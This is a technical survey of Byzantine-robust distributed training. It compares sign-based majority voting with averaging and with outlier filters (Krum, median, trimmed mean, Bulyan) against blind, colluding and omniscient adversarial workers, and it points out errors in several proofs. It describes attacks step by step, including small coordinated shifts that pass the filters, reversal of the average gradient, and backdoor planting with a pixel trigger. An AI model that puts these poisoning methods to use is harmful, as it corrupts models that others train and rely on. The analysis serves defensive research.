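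Averaging does about as well as the vote against exact inversion. With three inverters among seven workers and S = 1, the average has the correct sign 65% of the time and the vote 66%. Bernstein and colleagues claim that the vote, "unlike SGD" (ordinary training with averaged gradients), is robust when up to half of the workers are adversarial. The vote is more robust than SGD because adversaries can also enlarge their gradients.

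### From correct votes to convergence

The remaining step is to show that a vote that is usually right reduces the loss. If every vote were correct, moving each parameter by η would lower the loss by about η‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. Each wrong vote costs 2η|gᵢ|, because the parameter moves up the slope instead of down it. Curvature adds a term in η². The expected change in one round is therefore at most

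−η‖g‖₁ + (η²/2)‖L‖₁ + 2η Σᵢ |gᵢ|·P(the vote on i fails).

With a mini-batch of n examples, S for coordinate i is at least |gᵢ|√n/σᵢ. Substituting the bound on failure into the last term cancels |gᵢ| and leaves σᵢ/((1 − 2α)√(Mn)). The cancellation occurs because wrong votes do more harm on coordinates with larger gradients but are correspondingly rarer there.

Bernstein and colleagues then add up the changes over K rounds. Since the loss starts at f₀ and cannot fall below f*, the slopes cannot stay large throughout. With a learning rate of η = √((f₀ − f*)/(‖L‖₁K)) and a mini-batch of n = K examples, the result is

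[average of E‖g‖₁ over the K rounds]² ≤ (4/√N)·[‖σ‖₁/((1 − 2α)√M) + √(‖L‖₁(f₀ − f*))]²,

where N = K² is the number of examples each worker processes. As K grows, the average slope shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/√K. Training thus reaches places where the loss is nearly flat, though the theorem does not guarantee that these are minima.

Adversaries affect only the noise term, which they multiply by 1/(1 − 2α). This factor is 5 when 40% of the workers invert their gradients, 7 when three in seven do, and 50 when 49% do. The noise term shrinks only as 1/√M, so the server again needs 25 times as many workers to compensate when 40% of them invert.

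The choice n = K is the least realistic part of the theorem. A run of 1,000 rounds needs mini-batches of 1,000 examples, so each worker processes a million examples. Halving the bound on the average slope takes four times as many rounds and mini-batches four times as large, which is 16 times the work. The batch has to grow because the noise term in each round depends on n. With a fixed batch size, extra rounds would not remove that term, and the bound would not approach zero.

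Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that workers may not be able to process such large batches quickly. They prove convergence even with one example per batch for a single worker with no adversaries. They expect the two proofs could be combined but leave this for later work.

### Why symmetry and blindness matter

The assumption of symmetric, single-peaked noise guarantees that p is at least one half, and the proof fails without it. In the earlier example, an estimate is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise, so the true gradient is 4.1 but p is only 0.1. Seven honest workers would then get the vote right about 0.3% of the time. If three of them inverted their signs, the vote would be right 26% of the time, so inversion cannot be the worst attack here. Averaging avoids this problem because the average of honest estimates has a mean of 4.1 whatever the shape of the noise.

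Larger batches help because averaging many examples makes the noise closer to normal. A worker gets the sign right 52% of the time when it averages seven draws from this distribution and 96% of the time when it averages 30.

The proof relies on the assumption that adversaries are blind when it treats an adversary's vote as correct with probability 1 − p. An adversary that saw its estimate and knew the true sign would always vote incorrectly. Bernstein and colleagues point this out and add that cooperating adversaries "could use this power to control the vote". One version of their abstract says that adversaries are not allowed to coordinate, but the version in the conference record omits this condition.

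The proof also requires the adversaries' errors to be independent. Adversaries can break this condition without seeing any gradient in advance, by agreeing to draw the same training examples. If the three inverters among seven workers do this, their estimates are identical and they always vote the same way. At S = 1, this lowers the chance of a correct vote from 66% to 58%. All three inverters help the honest side when their shared estimate is wrong, but that happens only 16% of the time.

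### Tests of the vote against blind workers

Bernstein and colleagues tested the method in 2018–19 by training ResNet-50, a 50-layer image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They used seven machines and had up to three of them send the negatives of their signs. The network still learned with three adversaries (43% of the machines), but training was slightly unstable. They had tuned the learning rate for a run without adversaries, and lowering it made training stable again.

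Such instability is to be expected when a vote is only slightly better than chance. In sign-based training, a parameter moves by the full η however narrow the majority is, so unreliable votes push it back and forth. With a smaller η, more votes contribute to the same distance, and their errors partly cancel. Bernstein and colleagues also went beyond their theorem by testing Signum, the version with momentum, which their proof excludes.

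A second test compared the vote with Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several of the messages it accepts. Seven workers trained ResNet-18, a smaller network, on CIFAR10 with 64 examples each per round and no momentum. Some adversaries multiplied their gradients by −10. Others multiplied them by 10 and gave each coordinate a random sign. Multi-Krum requires a preset number of adversaries, which Bernstein and colleagues set to two, the highest it allows with seven workers. With more than two adversaries, Multi-Krum failed completely, while the accuracy of the vote declined gradually.

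This shows an advantage of the vote, which needs no such setting and tolerates three adversaries in seven, while Multi-Krum tolerates two. But the comparison tests Multi-Krum against more adversaries than it was designed for, and it uses enlarged gradients, which have no extra effect on a vote.

Akoun and Meyer compared voting with plain averaging against workers that inverted their gradients without enlarging them. On handwritten digits, averaging still worked, but training took much longer when 30% or 40% of the workers inverted their gradients. signSGD was less affected and Signum less still, although both ended with lower accuracy than averaging. In a simpler test with logistic regression, all the methods again learned despite the blind adversaries, and voting kept accuracy higher than averaging did as the number of adversaries grew.

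The slowdown of averaging fits the formula, which gives an expected step of 40% of its normal length when 30% of workers invert their gradients and 20% when 40% do. Akoun and Meyer also cut the learning rate tenfold at fixed intervals, which leaves a slowed run less time to catch up.

Inverters slow voting less than averaging when the gradient is clear. With normally distributed noise and S = 1, three inverters among seven workers reduce a parameter's expected movement to about a third of what it would be without them under voting, and to a seventh under averaging. At S = 0.1, both fall to about a seventh. Voting's advantage may therefore be larger on easy problems such as digit recognition than late in the training of a large network, when most coordinates are noisy.

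## Majority voting against workers that know the true gradient

A blind adversary that inverts its own signs votes correctly whenever its estimate was wrong. If its sign accuracy p is 0.6, that happens in two votes out of five. An omniscient adversary knows the true sign and can always vote against it. A majority vote therefore withstands fewer omniscient adversaries than blind ones, and the difference depends on how often the honest workers are right.

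### The most damaging vote

For one coordinate in one round, let G be the number of correct votes from honest workers and B the number from adversaries. The server finds the true sign if G + B is more than M/2. Honest workers send their signs without seeing anyone else's, so the adversaries can influence only B. For any G, lowering B can make a correct result wrong but never a wrong result correct. The best attack is therefore for every adversary to vote against the true sign, which makes B = 0. Randomising or splitting their votes cannot improve on this.

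Mengoli and colleagues are right that opposing every true sign does the most damage in one small step, because the costs of wrong votes add up across coordinates. (With large steps, the curvature that links different parameters could make some other combination of signs worse.)

The argument is weaker over many rounds, because adversaries might allow a good step now to lead training towards a poor minimum later. Mengoli and colleagues exclude this strategy by assuming that adversaries cannot know future values of the loss. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that powerful adversaries might use it, and their theorem does not rule it out.

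### How many omniscient adversaries the vote tolerates

If every adversary votes wrongly, all the correct votes come from the (1 − α)M honest workers. Their expected number is (1 − α)Mp, which exceeds M/2 only if

α < 1 − 1/(2p).

Majority voting can tolerate any fraction of blind inverters below one half, as long as each honest worker's probability p of voting for the correct sign is above one half. If the adversaries know the true gradient, the limit is lower than one half unless honest workers are always right.

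If a correct vote counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, an honest worker that votes correctly with probability p contributes 2p − 1 on average. A blind inverter contributes −(2p − 1) on average, so it cancels one honest worker. An omniscient adversary always contributes −1, so it cancels 1/(2p − 1) honest workers, or five when p = 0.6.

| S, with normal noise | Sign accuracy p | Omniscient adversaries tolerated | Honest workers that one adversary cancels |
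|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | Below 49% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.84 | Below 41% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | Below 28% | 2.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | Below 17% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | Below 7% | 13 |

Many adversaries know something about the true gradient but not all of it. *Sign-Based Gradient Descent With Heterogeneous Data* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) covers these cases with one formula. Let p be the probability that an honest worker votes correctly and q the probability that an adversary votes wrongly. With many workers, the majority is right if the number of adversaries is less than (2p − 1)/(2q − 1) times the number of honest workers. Setting q = 1 gives the limit for omniscient adversaries, and setting q = p gives the limit for blind inverters, which is half of all workers. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.8, the limit is one adversary for every three honest workers, or a quarter of the total. The formula assumes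 that the workers' errors are independent, which is not true of colluders.

### An example with 27 workers

Bernstein and colleagues and Mengoli and colleagues both used 27 workers in some of their tests. With 27 workers, the server needs 14 correct votes. The table gives the chance that the vote fails against three kinds of adversary when p is 0.6. As in Mengoli and colleagues' digit tests, the colluders send the opposite of the majority vote of their own estimates. They toss a coin if they tie. The figures come from summing the binomial probabilities, since none of the papers covers this case.

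| Adversaries among 27 workers | Blind inverters | Colluders | Omniscient adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 4 | 23% | 30% | 44% |
| 5 | 25% | 38% | 55% |
| 6 | 28% | 45% | 65% |
| 7 | 30% | 53% | 75% |
| 9 | 36% | 66% | 91% |
| 13 | 48% | 77% | 99.9% |

The vote succeeds more than half the time against up to 13 blind inverters, six colluders or four omniscient adversaries. With nine adversaries, a third of the workers, the vote fails 36% of the time if they invert blindly and 91% of the time if they know the true sign. Against nine omniscient adversaries, the vote succeeds only if at least 14 of the 18 honest workers are right, but on average only about 11 are.

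The expected number of correct votes predicts how many blind or omniscient adversaries majority voting can tolerate. With 27 workers, the threshold is 13.5 correct votes. Thirteen inverters leave an expected 13.6, just above the threshold. Four omniscient adversaries leave 13.8, also above it, but five leave 13.2, which is below.

The expected number of correct votes is misleading when adversaries collude. Seven colluders identify the true sign 71% of the time and all vote against it. The other 29% of the time, they all vote for it by mistake. They therefore supply 2.0 correct votes on average, and the honest workers supply 12. The total of 14.0 is above the threshold of 13.5, but the vote still fails 53% of the time. When the colluders misidentify the sign, their seven correct votes make the majority larger than it needs to be. When they identify it correctly, the honest workers reach 14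 correct votes only a quarter of the time. Seven independent adversaries that each voted against the true sign 71% of the time would do less damage, with the same expected number of correct votes.

In small groups, a single omniscient adversary can make the vote wrong more often than right. With one among seven workers, the vote is right 95% of the time at S = 1, 66% at S = 0.4 and 42% at S = 0.1. With three, all four honest workers have to be right, so the vote is right only 50%, 18% and 8% of the time. If the three were blind inverters instead, the vote would still be right more than half the time.

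### Why the vote fails near an optimum

Honest workers become less accurate as the model approaches a minimum, because the true gradient shrinks while the sampling noise remains. S falls towards zero and p towards one half, so the limit 1 − 1/(2p) falls towards zero. With normal noise and small S, this limit is about 0.8S, so halving the gradient roughly halves the fraction of omniscient adversaries that the vote can tolerate.

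For a given fraction α of adversaries, the limit determines how large a gradient must be for the honest workers to be able to win the vote. If α is 0.2, p must be above 1/(2 × 0.8) = 0.625. With normal noise, that requires the true gradient coordinate to exceed 0.32 standard deviations of a worker's batch estimate. This required ratio of gradient to standard deviation, S*, is 0.14 when 10% of workers are adversaries and 0.97 when 40% are.

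In the first section's example, the true gradient was (0.5, −0.2, 0.05) and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. With many workers, 20% of them omniscient adversaries, majority voting would give the correct sign on the first two coordinates and the wrong sign on the third, where the gradient's magnitude is below the required 0.16.

Adding workers in the same proportions does not help on coordinates where the honest workers are expected to lose the vote, because it makes the wrong result more certain. With 1,000 workers and S = 0.1, the vote is right 93% of the time if 200 of them blindly invert their own sign estimates, but less than once in a million rounds if those 200 know the true sign.

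The adversaries can therefore hold a parameter away from its best value. Mengoli and colleagues, for instance, tested omniscient adversaries on an artificial problem with 1,000 parameters. The loss is ½(x₁² + x₂² + …), so the gradient in each parameter equals the parameter itself. The noise on one example has a standard deviation of 1. If nine of the 27 workers are omniscient, p must exceed 0.75, which requires S to be above about 0.67.

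With one example per batch, the honest workers pull a parameter towards zero until it is about 0.67 away. If it gets closer, the adversaries win the vote and push it back, so it hovers near that distance, apart from the jitter of the steps. With 500 examples per batch, the distance shrinks to 0.03. Blind inverters cannot hold a parameter away from zero like this, because on average the vote always moves it in the right direction.

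This limit is hard to see in a theorem with a fixed p. Akoun and Meyer, and Mengoli and colleagues, both assume that α stays below 1 − 1/(2p) for one constant p, which therefore has to hold for every coordinate in every round. They conclude that the gradient shrinks towards zero, but a shrinking gradient lowers p and can break the assumption. Mengoli and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a remark, where they note that earlier work found Byzantine tolerance to fail when gradients become small and give this as a reason for adding momentum.

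Their conclusion can still hold because the theorems use larger batches in longer runs (n = K, as in Bernstein and colleagues' proof). Larger batches reduce the noise, so S does not have to fall as the gradient shrinks. The proof does not need a fixed p. A failed vote on coordinate i reduces progress by 2η|gᵢ| compared with a correct vote. With many workers, the adversaries reliably win only if S is below S*, which means that |gᵢ| is below S*σᵢ/√n. The harm on each coordinate is therefore at most about 2ηS*σᵢ/√n, which vanishes as the batch size n grows.

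None of the papers makes this argument, but it uses only steps from them. It implies that training with ever larger batches converges against any fraction of omniscient adversaries below one half. With a fixed batch size, training stalls at slopes of about S*σᵢ/√n. For blind inverters, the corresponding noise term also shrinks in proportion to 1/√M as workers join. If omniscient adversaries remain a constant fraction of the workers, adding workers does not change S*, so only better estimates from the honest workers can lower the slopes at which training stalls.

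### Three ways to prove the threshold

Three groups derived the limit 1 − 1/(2p), each using a different method to bound the chance that the vote fails. The limit is the only result that all three proofs share.

Jin, Huang and colleagues first published this limit, in a different form, in *Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2020). Their attackers compute the gradient over the whole training set and send the opposite of each sign. With H honest workers that are wrong with average probability p̄, the vote can tolerate at most H(1 − 2p̄) attackers. Mengoli and colleagues show that the two forms are equivalent, since p̄ = 1 − p and H = (1 − α)M.

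The honest workers in this proof may differ in accuracy, and the noise need not be symmetric. To allow this, Jin and colleagues need a second condition. They bound the probability of a wrong vote with an exponential inequality and require the bound to be below one half by some positive margin. Mengoli and colleagues criticise the proof because it gives no formula for that margin.

The second condition is strict for small groups. With 27 honest workers, no attackers and p = 0.6, the bound on the failure rate is 58%, so Jin and colleagues' theorem gives no guarantee. The true failure rate is 14%, and the vote still succeeds more often than not if omniscient attackers replace four of the 27 workers. With 10% attackers and the same p, the theorem gives a guarantee only for groups of about 190 workers or more. As the number of workers grows, the fraction of attackers for which the theorem guarantees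 success approaches the limit.

Jin and colleagues also give every coordinate its own p̄ in every round, so the problem near an optimum is visible in their theorem. They note in the 2020 paper that resilience tends to decline during training, and they respond by giving more weight to workers with good records. But they define the number of attackers that training can tolerate as the minimum over all coordinates. If that definition is taken literally, one coordinate with a gradient of zero would reduce the whole model's tolerance to zero, even though a wrong vote there does almost no harm.

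Akoun and Meyer try to drop the assumption of symmetric, single-peaked noise. They replace the bound on the probability of a wrong sign with 1 − p ≤ 1/(2S²), citing Chebyshev's inequality. By that inequality, the noise exceeds the true gradient in size, in either direction, with probability at most 1/S². Only noise in one direction produces a wrong sign, but halving the probability requires the two directions to be equally likely, so the bound still relies on the symmetry they wanted to avoid.

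A counterexample shows the error. Noise that equals −2 with probability 0.2 and +0.5 with probability 0.8 has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the true gradient is 1.99, the estimate is either −0.01 or 2.49, so its sign is wrong 20% of the time. Akoun and Meyer's bound is only 12.6%. Cantelli's inequality gives the correct one-sided bound, 1/(1 + S²), which is 20.2% here.

This mistake has little effect on Akoun and Meyer's theorem. If they had used 1/S² without the factor of one half, the noise term in their convergence rate would have been larger by a factor of √2. The theorem also requires p to be above one half, which is a more serious restriction. In the earlier example of asymmetric noise, p is only 0.1, so the theorem does not apply even if every worker is honest.

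Mengoli and colleagues keep all four of Bernstein and colleagues' assumptions. Applying Cantelli's inequality to the honest votes gives

P(failure) ≤ √((1 − α)p(1 − p)) / (2√M·((1 − α)p − 1/2)).

They then use the inequality p(1 − p)/(p − 1/2)² ≤ 4/S² from the blind case. Taking its square root and substituting it gives

P(failure) ≤ (1/(S√M)) · √(1 − α)(p − 1/2)/((1 − α)p − 1/2).

The March 2025 version of the paper gives the first factor as 1/(4S√M), which is four times too small. With no adversaries, the second factor equals 1, so the first factor should equal Bernstein and colleagues' bound of 1/(S√M).

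The smaller bound is also false. A counterexample is 27 honest workers with uniform noise, meaning noise that is equally likely to fall anywhere within a fixed range. This noise is symmetric, and Gauss's inequality covers it as a limiting case of single-peaked noise. At S = 0.25, p is 0.572 and the vote fails 22% of the time, but the bound with the 4 is only 19%.

The paper also gives two different convergence rates. The noise term in the theorem is larger than the one at the end of the proof by a factor of √p/(p − 1/2), which is 7.7 at p = 0.6. The theorem's rate is correct, but the paper's steps do not lead to it. Gauss's inequality implies that 1 − p is at most 2/(9S²) for every S, so √(1 − p) is less than 1/(2S). Substituting this into the first bound above gives the theorem's rate, including its factor of one quarter.

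The proofs can be compared by the number that multiplies ‖σ‖₁/√M, the noise term in the convergence rate. The last column uses p = 0.6 and α = 0.1.

| Proof | Multiplier of the noise term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues, blind adversaries | 1/(1 − 2α) | 1.25 |
| Akoun and Meyer | 1/(2√2·((1 − α)p − 1/2)) | 8.8 |
| Akoun and Meyer, corrected for asymmetric noise | 1/(2((1 − α)p − 1/2)) | 12.5 |
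| Mengoli and colleagues, theorem | √((1 − α)p)/(4((1 − α)p − 1/2)) | 4.6 |
| Mengoli and colleagues, end of proof | √(1 − α)(p − 1/2)/(4((1 − α)p − 1/2)) | 0.6 |
| Mengoli and colleagues, end of proof, corrected | √(1 − α)(p − 1/2)/((1 − α)p − 1/2) | 2.4 |

The uncorrected multiplier of 0.6 is lower than the one for blind adversaries, and even lower than the multiplier of 1 for no adversaries. With the correction, 10% omniscient adversaries give a noise term about twice as large as 10% blind ones. At 15%, the multiplier is 9.2 for omniscient adversaries, compared with 1.4 for blind ones. The omniscient multiplier is this large because 15% is close to the limit of 16.7%.

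Even the corrected bounds are loose. With one omniscient adversary among 27 workers and p = 0.6, Cantelli's inequality bounds the failure rate at 59%, while the true rate is 20%. The limit 1 − 1/(2p) predicts the outcome much better than any of the convergence rates.

### Tests with informed adversaries

Akoun and Meyer tested a coordinated attack that differs from the one in their proof. The adversaries first collect the honest workers' signs. Let s be the sum of those signs on one coordinate and f the number of adversaries. If |s| > f, the adversaries cannot change the outcome, and they all vote against the honest majority. Otherwise, they try to cancel s exactly and split their remaining votes evenly. In Akoun and Meyer's code, a tie leaves the parameter unchanged. If the number of workers is odd, a tie is impossible, and the attack reverses the result by one vote.

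Their written description seems to swap two groups of adversaries. It has f − s of them vote against the honest majority and the other s split evenly, but cancelling the honest majority's margin of s takes s opposing votes. If s is 4 and f is 5, the attack as described has a net effect of one vote and the honest workers win by three, although the adversaries could have reversed the result by all voting against them.

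Even with that corrected, the attack is weaker than the one in the proof. Adversaries that could push a parameter in the wrong direction often only freeze it. They also oppose the honest majority instead of the true gradient, so they help whenever the honest majority is wrong.

Majority voting withstood this attack well. On logistic regression, signSGD still learned, and Signum resisted the attack better. On handwritten digits, signSGD learned, but its accuracy declined once more than 30% of the workers were adversaries. Signum was about as accurate as ordinary distributed training, even when almost half of the workers were adversaries. With plain averaging, one adversary can stop training completely by sending the negative of the sum of all the other gradients.

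Akoun and Meyer take these results as support for their theorem, but the support is limited. The theorem excludes momentum, so it does not cover the strongest results, which come from Signum. It also concerns adversaries that always oppose the true sign, and with such adversaries a limit close to one half would require honest workers to get the sign right nearly all the time. The experiments used a single random seed and fairly easy problems.

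Mengoli and colleagues' tests on the same digits used more damaging adversaries, the colluders of the table above. Each of the 27 workers had its own part of the training set. The outcome depended strongly on the batch size:

- With 64 examples per batch, the network did not learn if more than 33% of the workers were adversaries.
- With 256, it did not learn with 48% adversaries.
- With 512, it learned with up to 48%, which is 13 workers out of 27.

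These results fit the limit surprisingly well. To withstand nine omniscient adversaries among 27 workers, honest workers need a p of 0.75, which with normal noise means an S of 0.67. Suppose the coordinates that matter most for learning just reached this level with a batch size of 64. Because noise falls with the square root of the batch size, S would have been about 1.35 with 256 examples and 1.9 with 512. This would raise p to 0.91 and 0.97, enough for the vote to tolerate 12 and 13 omniscient adversaries. The colluders did not know the true gradient, but at p = 0.75 nine of them would find the true sign 95% of the time, so they were almost omniscient on these coordinates.

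The fit may be partly luck. A network has no single S, and Mengoli and colleagues ran each setting only once. The runs also differed in length, with 500 rounds for the smallest batch and 200 for the others, so each worker processed 32,000 examples with the smallest batch and 102,400 with the largest. The appendix lists a momentum of 0.9 and some weight decay, neither of which the theorem covers. Momentum probably made the honest workers more accurate than their batch sizes alone would have.

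Honest workers can vote wrongly because their data differ, as well as because of sampling noise. In one of the 2020 tests by Jin and colleagues, 31 honest workers computed exact gradients on their own images of handwritten digits, but each worker had only some of the ten digits. The attackers had the whole training set and so knew the true gradient. With four kinds of digit per worker, four attackers lowered the accuracy of signSGD from 90.5% to 81.5%. With two kinds per worker, the honest workers agreed less often, and accuracy was only 70.0% before any attack. The same four attackers, 11% of all workers, lowered it to 47.4%.

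## Averaging and outlier filters against informed or colluding workers

In a sign vote among 27 workers, even an omniscient adversary has only one vote. If the server averages full gradients instead, the same adversary can decide the whole update.

### One worker can choose the average

On the first coordinate of the earlier example, the five workers' estimates were 0.9, 0.2, −0.4, 1.1 and 0.7. Suppose worker 3 is an adversary and sees the other four values. Their sum is 2.9, so it sends −2.9. The average is then zero and the parameter does not move. If the adversary does this on every coordinate, training stops. It can also set the average to any other value. To make the average −0.5, the reverse of the true gradient, it sends 5 × (−0.5) − 2.9 = −5.4.

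Blanchard and colleagues proved that this works against every linear rule, meaning any rule that multiplies each message by a fixed non-zero weight λ and adds up the results. If the adversary is worker b and wants the output to be some vector U, it sends

(U − Σ λᵢgᵢ) / λ_b,

where the sum runs over all the other workers. Their contributions cancel, and the output is U. Giving the adversary a smaller weight only means that it has to send a larger message. A weight of zero would protect the server, but the server would have to know which worker to exclude.

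An adversary must see the other workers' gradients to steer the average precisely. A worker that sees none of them can still ruin the average by sending huge random numbers, which will move the parameters to useless values.

The cancelling message is also large, and outlier filters are designed to detect such messages. With 27 workers and a signal-to-noise ratio S of 1 on every coordinate, it is about 19 times as long as an honest message. At S = 0.1 it is about six times as long, because the noise in the other 26 messages partly cancels when the adversary adds them up.

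### Four filters

**Krum.** Blanchard and colleagues named their filter after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. Krum ignores distant messages, so that colluders cannot use them to drag the average towards one of their own. If f is the number of adversaries the server prepares for, each message gets the score

s(i) = Σ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖²,

where the sum runs over only the M − f − 2 messages nearest to gᵢ. The message with the lowest score becomes the update. Blanchard and colleagues' theorem requires 2f + 2 < M. An adversary has at most f − 1 accomplices, so at least M − 2f − 1 of the neighbours in its score are honest. Under the theorem's condition, that is two or more, so a message far from all the honest ones cannot get a low score.

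In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, two filters that treat each coordinate separately. The trimmed mean discards the largest βM and smallest βM values, then averages the rest. It works if β is at least the adversarial fraction α and below one half.

Yin and colleagues also proved a limit on what any rule can achieve. If each worker holds n examples, the error in the learned parameters is at least of the order of

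α/√n + 1/√(nM).

Adding workers shrinks only the second term, so adversaries can always cause an error proportional to α times the noise of a single worker. For strongly convex (bowl-shaped) losses, the trimmed mean reaches this limit up to constants and logarithmic factors, and the median does too when each worker has enough data.

If 20% of the workers send values far below all the honest ones, the overall median is the 37.5th percentile of the honest values. With normal noise, that is 0.32 standard deviations below the true gradient. Omniscient adversaries start to win a sign vote at the same value, S = 0.32, because the majority sign is the sign of the median.

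*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018), which introduced Bulyan, showed that Krum can miss a huge difference on one coordinate when a model has many parameters, because it adds up squared differences over all coordinates. The squared distance between two honest messages is about 2dσ², where d is the number of parameters and σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each. The squared distance from the honest average to each honest message is only about dσ². An adversary can therefore add √d standard deviations (1,000 in a model with a million parameters) to one coordinate of that average and send a message that is no farther from the honest messages than they are from each other.

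Bulyan combines both kinds of filter:

1. The server applies Krum, or a similar rule, repeatedly until it has selected M − 2f messages.
2. For each coordinate, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the M − 4f values closest to that median.

The second step removes the huge value on a single coordinate. However, Bulyan tolerates fewer adversaries, since it needs at least 4f + 3 workers. It also discards a lot of information from honest workers. With 51 workers and f = 12, the update for each parameter is an average of three values.

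| Rule | Condition | Adversaries tolerated among 27 workers | Among 50 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, or any linear rule | None tolerated | 0 | 0 |
| Krum | 2f + 2 < M | 12 | 23 |
| Coordinate-wise median | f < M/2 | 13 | 24 |
| Trimmed mean | f ≤ βM < M/2 | 13 | 24 |
| Bulyan | 4f + 3 ≤ M | 6 | 11 |

### Why filters stop an enlarged gradient

A gradient that a blind adversary has multiplied by −10 is far from the honest ones because its mean is wrong and its noise is ten times as large. Its average squared distance from an honest message is 121S² + 101 per coordinate, in units of σ², compared with 2 between two honest messages. At S = 1, it is therefore about ten times as far from an honest message as another honest message would be. At S = 0.1, where the gradient is small relative to the noise, it is still about seven times as far away because of the enlarged noise.

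Sending identical copies does not help colluding workers much against Krum. Suppose 11 of 25 workers all send the same enlarged message at S = 1. Ten of the 12 distances in each copy's score are zero, but the other two add up to 444. An honest worker's score is about 24, so Krum rejects the copies.

A message that is inverted but not enlarged has a squared distance of only 4S² + 2 from an honest message. At S = 0.1, it is 1% farther away than another honest message is, which fits Krum's poor results in tests by Allen-Zhu and colleagues.

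Knowing the true gradient helps adversaries shift the median even when their messages are enormous. If 20% of the workers multiply their own gradients by −10, the median moves 0.23 standard deviations in the wrong direction at S = 1 but only 0.03 at S = 0.1, because an adversary whose own gradient has the wrong sign sends a value with the right sign. Omniscient adversaries move the median by 0.32 standard deviations in both cases, which is enough to reverse its sign at S = 0.1.

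### Small shifts that pass every filter

Baruch and colleagues designed their attack to get small changes past these filters. It has three steps:

1. The colluders compute honest updates from their own data.
2. For each coordinate, they calculate the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of these updates.
3. They all send μ + zσ, where z is small enough for the value to lie within the honest workers' spread.

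The shift has the same sign on every coordinate, regardless of the true gradient's direction, so it speeds up training on some coordinates. It still does damage because it is constant and accumulates over many rounds, whereas random errors of the same size would largely cancel.

Baruch and colleagues choose z by working out how far the colluders can go while still controlling the median. A majority of 50 workers is 26, so 24 colluders need s = 2 honest workers whose values lie beyond the colluders' own. In the 2019 preprint, z is the point with a fraction (50 − 2)/50 = 0.96 of a normal distribution below it, which gives z = 1.75.

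This calculation should divide by 26, the number of honest workers. The fraction is then (26 − 2)/26 = 0.923, which gives z = 1.43. A review published by NeurIPS (2019), the conference that accepted the paper, also writes the condition with the number of honest workers in the denominator.

At z = 1.43, at least two of the 26 honest values lie beyond the colluders' value on 60% of coordinates. At z = 1.75, that happens on only 28%, despite the preprint's claim that it happens "with high probability". The mistake barely weakens the attack. When fewer than two honest values lie beyond the colluders', the median is still at or near the largest honest values, because nearly half of all messages are on that side.

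The example also has more adversaries than two of the filters can handle, since with 50 workers Krum tolerates at most 23 and Bulyan 11. Baruch and colleagues used fewer colluders in their experiments. They trained a small network on CIFAR10 with 51 workers, about 20% of whom colluded, and set z = 1. The network reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack, so it could not have lost 66 percentage points, and the falls they report must be relative.

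| Rule | Calculated shift of the update, in standard deviations | Relative loss of accuracy | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.2 | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.5 | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 0.8 | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 1.0 | 66% | 20% |

The shifts in the second column are derived from the definitions of the rules, not taken from the paper, and assume that ten of 51 workers collude and that the honest values are normally distributed. They explain the order of the results well. Averaging dilutes the colluders' shift with the other 80% of the messages. The trimmed mean in this test averages the values closest to the median, which include all ten of the colluders' values but only about half of the honest ones. Bulyan discards even more honest values. Krum picks a single message, which comes from a colluder.

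Krum does so because the colluders' message contains less noise than an honest one. Its squared distance from an honest message is 1 + z² per coordinate, in units of σ², compared with 2 between two honest messages. If z is below 1, the colluders' message is closer to the honest messages than they are to each other, and a single colluder is enough. Identical copies lower the score further, because the distance between copies is zero.

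Another test by Baruch and colleagues supports this explanation. They shifted every worker's messages by the same z and used no defence, and accuracy on CIFAR10 fell to 28.4% at z = 0.5 and to 20.9% at z = 1. Krum's accuracy of 20% with a fifth of the workers colluding is almost the same as the z = 1 result, where every worker's messages were shifted.

With ten colluders among 51 workers, the preprint's formula gives 0.48 as the largest z at which the colluders could expect to control the median. They used z = 1, but they did not need to control the median, because values near it were enough to get into the trimmed mean.

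On handwritten digits, an easier task, the same shifts did less harm. When every worker shifted its messages by one standard deviation, accuracy fell only from 96.1% to 82.4%. Baruch and colleagues suggest that workers agree more closely on easy tasks, which leaves an attacker less room to shift messages undetected. They state in the published abstract that the attack depends on high enough variance between workers.

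The colluders never saw an honest worker's gradient, but twelve workers with similar data can estimate the honest mean to within about 0.3 standard deviations, which is accurate enough for a shift of one standard deviation or more. They must have data like everyone else's and pool it, so they know and coordinate far more than a blind worker that inverts its own gradient. Still, a defence cannot rely on hiding the honest gradients from them.

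The attack also reverses the ranking of the defences. Averaging fails against a single worker that sends a huge message, which the filters remove, but against small shifts averaging does best and Krum worst. A server still can't safely return to averaging, because, as Baruch and colleagues point out, the colluders could have one worker send a huge message while the rest send small shifts. Filtering would discard the huge message but let the small shifts through.

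Small shifts can also plant a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer to certain inputs. The colluders train a network to give that answer and limit each parameter's change to a fraction of a standard deviation. In one test, the trigger was a bright five-by-five-pixel square in the corner of an image. With z = 0.2 and 12 colluders among 51 workers, the backdoor worked on 81% to 95% of CIFAR10 images under the three filters and on 7% under averaging. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 4 to 8 percentage points under the filters, a drop that a server training a new model might not notice. But averaging failed in a separate test on digits, where the changes were larger and the backdoor worked every time.

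### Reversing the average gradient

*Fall of Empires* describes a more direct attack, called inner-product manipulation. The adversaries know the honest gradients, average them to get ḡ, and all send

−ε·ḡ.

The paper argues that many filters guarantee only that the update is not too far from the honest workers' average. Near a minimum, that average is close to zero, so an update can be close to it and still point the wrong way.

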